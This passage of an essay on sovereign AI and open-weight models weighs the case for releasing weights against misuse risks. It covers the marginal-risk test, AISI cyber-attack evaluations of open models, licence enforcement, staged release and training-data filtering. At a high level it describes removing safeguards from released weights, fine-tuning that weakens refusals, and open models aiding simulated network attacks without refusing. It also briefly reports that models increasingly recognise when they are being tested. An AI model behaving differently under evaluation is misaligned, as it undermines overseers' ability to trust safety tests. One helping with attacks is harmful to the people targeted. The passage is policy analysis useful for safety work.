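The supply of base models is more concentrated. The 23 projects that built on open weights named 36 base models in total, and Llama accounted for 14. Chavez noted in May 2026 that Meta had judged its newer Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release, and that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, was also signalling a more closed approach. Countries can keep the versions they already have but can't count on getting newer ones. Fear of losing access to foreign suppliers is one reason more governments now train their own models. By June 2026 the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries,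 and CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) found that the number of models trained from scratch had roughly doubled every year.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) argues that building national models from scratch is often "an inefficient use of resources". It says that such models quickly fall behind the frontier and become obsolete, and that governments building them wrongly assume all the value of AI lies in the model. It recommends that governments adapt existing open models and spend the money on skills, tools, datasets and procurement. Ukraine took this approach when it chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the base for its national model. The institute's diagram of the AI stack draws on the 2024 framework paper that Debbah co-signed, and its view of where the value lies is close to the one he gave on the podcast.

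Training Falcon 180B took at least 3.35 million processor-hours, more than eight thousand times as many as TelecomGPT's further pretraining. Ten months after Falcon 180B's release, Debbah and his colleagues built TelecomGPT on Llama and Mistral rather than Falcon. In September 2025 two other Abu Dhabi organisations, the AI university MBZUAI and the technology company G42, released K2-Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If Falcon's purpose was to give the UAE a lasting base for its own applications, it had lost some of its most likely users within two years.

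The weakness in the institute's advice is that somebody must train the models that everyone else adapts. If only American and Chinese companies do so, every other country depends on their willingness to keep releasing weights. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, a supposedly wasteful choice, and its performance is well below the frontier. But the canton of Ticino was able to take the model for free and fine-tune it to translate confidential documents, which CNAS reports it did better than Meta's Llama Scout. Falcon 40B, with its permissive licence, could have served as a similar starting point for a while in 2023. The case for Falcon 180B is harder to make, because it cost much more and its makers soon turned to smaller models.

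## How the case for openness answers misuse and safety objections

A criminal who downloads an open-weight model can change it as freely as the canton of Ticino could change Apertus. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) used this fact to argue against releasing some of the powerful models they expected soon. They published the paper about three weeks after TII released Falcon 180B.

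A company that keeps a model on its own servers can look for abuse, ban abusers, fix weaknesses or shut the model down. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these powers over the copies others download. Anyone with enough skill can remove a released model's safeguards and pass the altered copy to people without that skill, and the developer doesn't see it happen. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one have no reason to switch.

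Defenders of openness often reply that public source code has made ordinary software more secure. Seger and colleagues accepted this for software but doubted that it applies to AI. A programmer who finds a flaw in a program can usually write a patch that fixes it completely, and users can install the patch within days. Flaws in a model take longer to study, and the fixes are often partial. The balance would therefore tilt toward attackers as models improved.

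They thought open release had so far done more good than harm, and that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. By that standard, Falcon 180B, which its makers ranked below GPT-4, was probably safe enough to publish.

The worry about misuse is less hypothetical now. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to develop biological weapons. They also found that testing before release had become less reliable because models more often recognise that they are being tested. That is a bigger problem for developers who cannot withdraw a model after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse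 of open models as a shared international concern for the same reason.

Bengio's team found that the benefits of releasing weights may outweigh the added risk, according to a summary in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. The team did not conclude that developers should stop releasing weights.

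### The risks Debbah names

In his June 2023 slides, Debbah warned builders about privacy and security, because a language model may handle sensitive information, and about bias and toxicity, which a model can pick up from its training text. He proposed using representative and diverse training data, testing carefully, applying debiasing techniques, and monitoring the model's output once it is in use. The slides do not cover deliberate misuse or catastrophic risks such as help with weapons. He was advising the gas industry on how to build a useful product, so the omission is weak evidence about his views.

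Some of the remedies work better than others once outsiders run the model. Choosing better data and reducing bias change the weights, so every copy keeps the result until someone retrains it. Testing shows how the released version behaves, but a fine-tuned version may behave differently. Only whoever operates the model can monitor it. A hospital that hosts Falcon can check what it tells patients, while TII cannot. Debbah's slide lists private servers and edge devices as places a model might run, and he now expects AI on phones and base stations, where often nobody will be checking the output.

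Fine-tuning, which Debbah recommends for dialects, can accidentally weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless, as Tse and colleagues point out. A team that tunes only for accurate, short answers, as TelecomGPT's did, could make the model less safe than the version it downloaded without noticing.

The Mozilla statement that Debbah signed addresses misuse more directly. It concedes that malicious actors can abuse open models, but says that they can abuse proprietary technology too, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

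### Safety in the system around the model

Basdevant and colleagues made a more developed argument in the framework paper from the Columbia meeting, which has sixteen authors and so cannot be credited to Debbah alone. They wrote that "safety must be a core consideration" and that safety measures belong more to the whole system than to the model. The system is the model plus everything a builder puts around it, such as an interface, content filters, usage logs and rules for users.

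Their reason is that a model lacks context. A program's owner and an intruder may use identical words to ask for its weak points. The surrounding system may have information about who is asking and what that person is allowed to do. They similarly argue that openness covers far more than weights. A developer can also publish its filters, test results and safety training data so that outsiders can look for faults, or give vetted researchers access before the public.

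This is good advice for organisations that want to be safe. A bank that builds a chatbot on an open model can install a filter and keep logs, and its customers cannot switch them off. But someone who runs the bare weights at home can leave out the filter. In an appendix, the sixteen authors say it is still disputed how to deal with guardrails that people can remove when weights are widely available.

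The argument is stronger if the system includes defences outside the computer. A company that sells synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used. Two-step logins and offline backups also protect a business whichever model a hacker uses. Bengio and colleagues list such measures but found little evidence on how well they work against AI-related harms. So society still has defences when models are open, but the case for openness relies on defences that few people have tested for this purpose.

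### The marginal-risk test, in 2024 and 2026

How strong those defences must be depends on the marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to what already exists. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step test for this risk that compares open models with closed models and existing tools such as web search. The Columbia paper, which Sayash Kapoor also co-wrote, summarises the test. If an open model only repeats what Wikipedia already has on a pathogen, its release adds very little risk. The team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

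One of their worked examples is using AI to find software security flaws automatically. The table compares their 2024 analysis with what has changed since.

| Step | Kapoor and colleagues, February 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws | Models can also carry out long attacks in simulated networks |
| 2. Risk without open models | Attackers have automated tools already and need only one flaw | Attackers also use closed AI models |
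| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, scanning, rewards for reporting flaws | Much the same |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known successful use of open models for this | Open models trail closed ones by months, with weak safeguards |
| 5. Ease of new defences | Defenders can use AI too, and have better access to their own systems | Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly foiled a real attack in 2025 |
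| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them | They still have better tools, but a shorter lead |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low, but they reached the opposite verdict on sexual images of real people made without consent. Open image models had made such images much easier to produce, had already caused clear harm, and ran on ordinary laptops. The marginal risk test can therefore also count against release.

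The newer evidence comes mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short security tasks and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In the network attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months.

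Safeguards hardly slowed the testers. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results probably overstate the danger to a well-guarded company. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers later found another open model, Kimi K3, to be better than GLM-5.2 at offensive tasks but far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with attacks either.

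These findings most weaken the assumptions in the sixth step. Only defenders with access to the best closed models still have better tools, and only for a few months. An organisation that takes a year to replace old software gains little from that lead. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the measured lag held, open models would have caught up with them between August and November, although AISI warned that its results could not predict this.

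The fourth step requires evidence that open release makes hard to collect. Much of what is known about hackers' use of AI comes from companies' own security analyses. No company can observe models running on private machines in the same way, so a lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring. The assessment also depends on the baseline. Almost any new model adds little risk compared with the open model released a month earlier, but many small increases can add up to a large one.

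The 2024 judgment that open models pose low marginal risk in cybersecurity no longer seems reliable for the strongest ones, though it probably still holds for the small models TII now makes. Kapoor's team never offered the marginal-risk test as a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### What Falcon's terms of use can do

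TII also tried to limit misuse by contract. The acceptable-use policy for Falcon 180B forbids using the model to break the law, exploit or harm minors, spread false information to hurt others, or defame and harass people. Falcon 7B and 40B, which are licensed under Apache 2.0, have no such policy. Strictly open-source licenses don't allow such restrictions, so the Falcon models that best fit Debbah's term "open-source" also have the fewest restrictions on use.

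Enforcement would fall mainly to TII, as the licensor. It could end an offender's licence, sue, or ask a website to take down a copy, but it would first have to learn about the misuse. A company with a public product and a legal department has reason to obey the licence terms, but a fraudster working alone has very little, and Kapoor and colleagues note that malicious users can easily ignore them. Tse and colleagues report that the terms also tend to get lost when people upload altered versions of a model.

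The restriction on offering Falcon 180B as a shared service may have given TII more control over misuse than the policy did, although its purpose seems to have been commercial. A hosting company that needs TII's permission can agree to watch for abuse. For everyone else, the policy mostly serves to inform honest developers of the uses TII rejects, which is roughly the value the Columbia paper attributes to such policies.

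### Openness as a defence

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter from July that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered versions are hard to trace. But the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength. They also argue that many teams examining the same model will find more of its weaknesses. Closed models can fail or be broken into as well, they add, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

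Debbah, TII and Khalifa University are not among the signatories, all of which are organisations. The letter is about American policy, so their absence is not evidence that they disagree. Several signatories, including Nvidia, AMD and Amazon, sell the chips or computing time that people need to run open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome, but that does not make the argument wrong.

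The argument for giving defenders access is convincing, since a company investigating a break-in may not want to send its records to an outside supplier. It is weaker as an argument for publishing every model, because a developer could still equip defenders by giving a new model to hospitals, banks and security firms some months before everyone else. The letter also relies on the comparison with open-source software without answering the objection Seger's team raised in 2023 that a flaw in a model is harder to patch.

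*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues instead that closing access moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. Weights are files that anyone can copy, so in this respect they resemble encryption software more than the centrifuges that governments track to limit nuclear weapons. The paper therefore recommends controls on hardware. Chinese laboratories make most of the leading open models, so an American ban on releases would leave those models in circulation. This is a good objection to one country acting alone, but it applies less to a developer deciding whether to release the first open model with some dangerous ability.

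### Releasing in stages

Some proposals make openness depend on what a developer can show about safety. Seger and colleagues recommend assessing a model's risks, including how others might alter it, and then, where necessary, releasing it gradually or giving access to vetted researchers. Tse and colleagues divide this approach into three zones. In the green zone, a developer can publish a model in full if the risk stays acceptable even after hostile modification. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages, and in the red zone, it should suspend release.

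The limits are stricter for open models than for closed ones because an open developer must consider the most harmful version that a well-resourced group could make from the weights, while a closed developer can judge its model with filters and monitoring in place. An open model stronger than the best closed models needs an outside audit and the most intensive testing, and one far behind them needs only light checks.

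Z.AI followed a similar path with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It gave the model to vetted security partners first, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is the company's favorable account of its own conduct. It does show that a leading open-model company will accept some delay.

Releasing a model in stages gives defenders more time and the developer a chance to stop. After the last stage, the developer can't recall the weights, just as if it had published them on the first day. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no common industry standard for deciding when to release an advanced model's weights. The European Union's voluntary code of practice, which encourages safeguards and clear documentation before release, is one of the closest substitutes.

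### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A safeguard for open models has to keep working even when someone tries to remove it. Filtering the training data is among the most promising safeguards, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each about the size of Falcon-7B. For some of them, they first removed text related to biological threats, using a keyword search to find suspicious documents and a classifier, a smaller model trained to sort text, to examine them. To see whether the missing knowledge would come back, they then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of such text, in as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning it more than ten times as long as models with safeguards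 added after training, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

This is much better than most safeguards for open weights, but it has limits. The 300 million tokens are less than a fifth of the telecom text that Debbah's team collected for TelecomGPT, so the experiment does not show what a well-funded group could achieve with more tokens. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The largest open models of 2026 are about 400 times the size of those in the experiment. Researchers also do not yet know in general which training text produces which ability.

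Filtering probably also suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can leave specialist writing on dangerous pathogens out of the training data and still have a good general model. Finding flaws in code takes similar skills to writing and repairing it, so removing the ability to find flaws would probably make a model worse at programming. AISI's results suggest that open models most need a durable safeguard in cybersecurity.

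Filtering also has to happen before or during the original training, so a team that builds on Llama or Qwen inherits whatever data Meta or Alibaba chose to keep. A country that trains its own model can make that choice itself, which adds a safety argument for controlling the training data to Debbah's cultural one.
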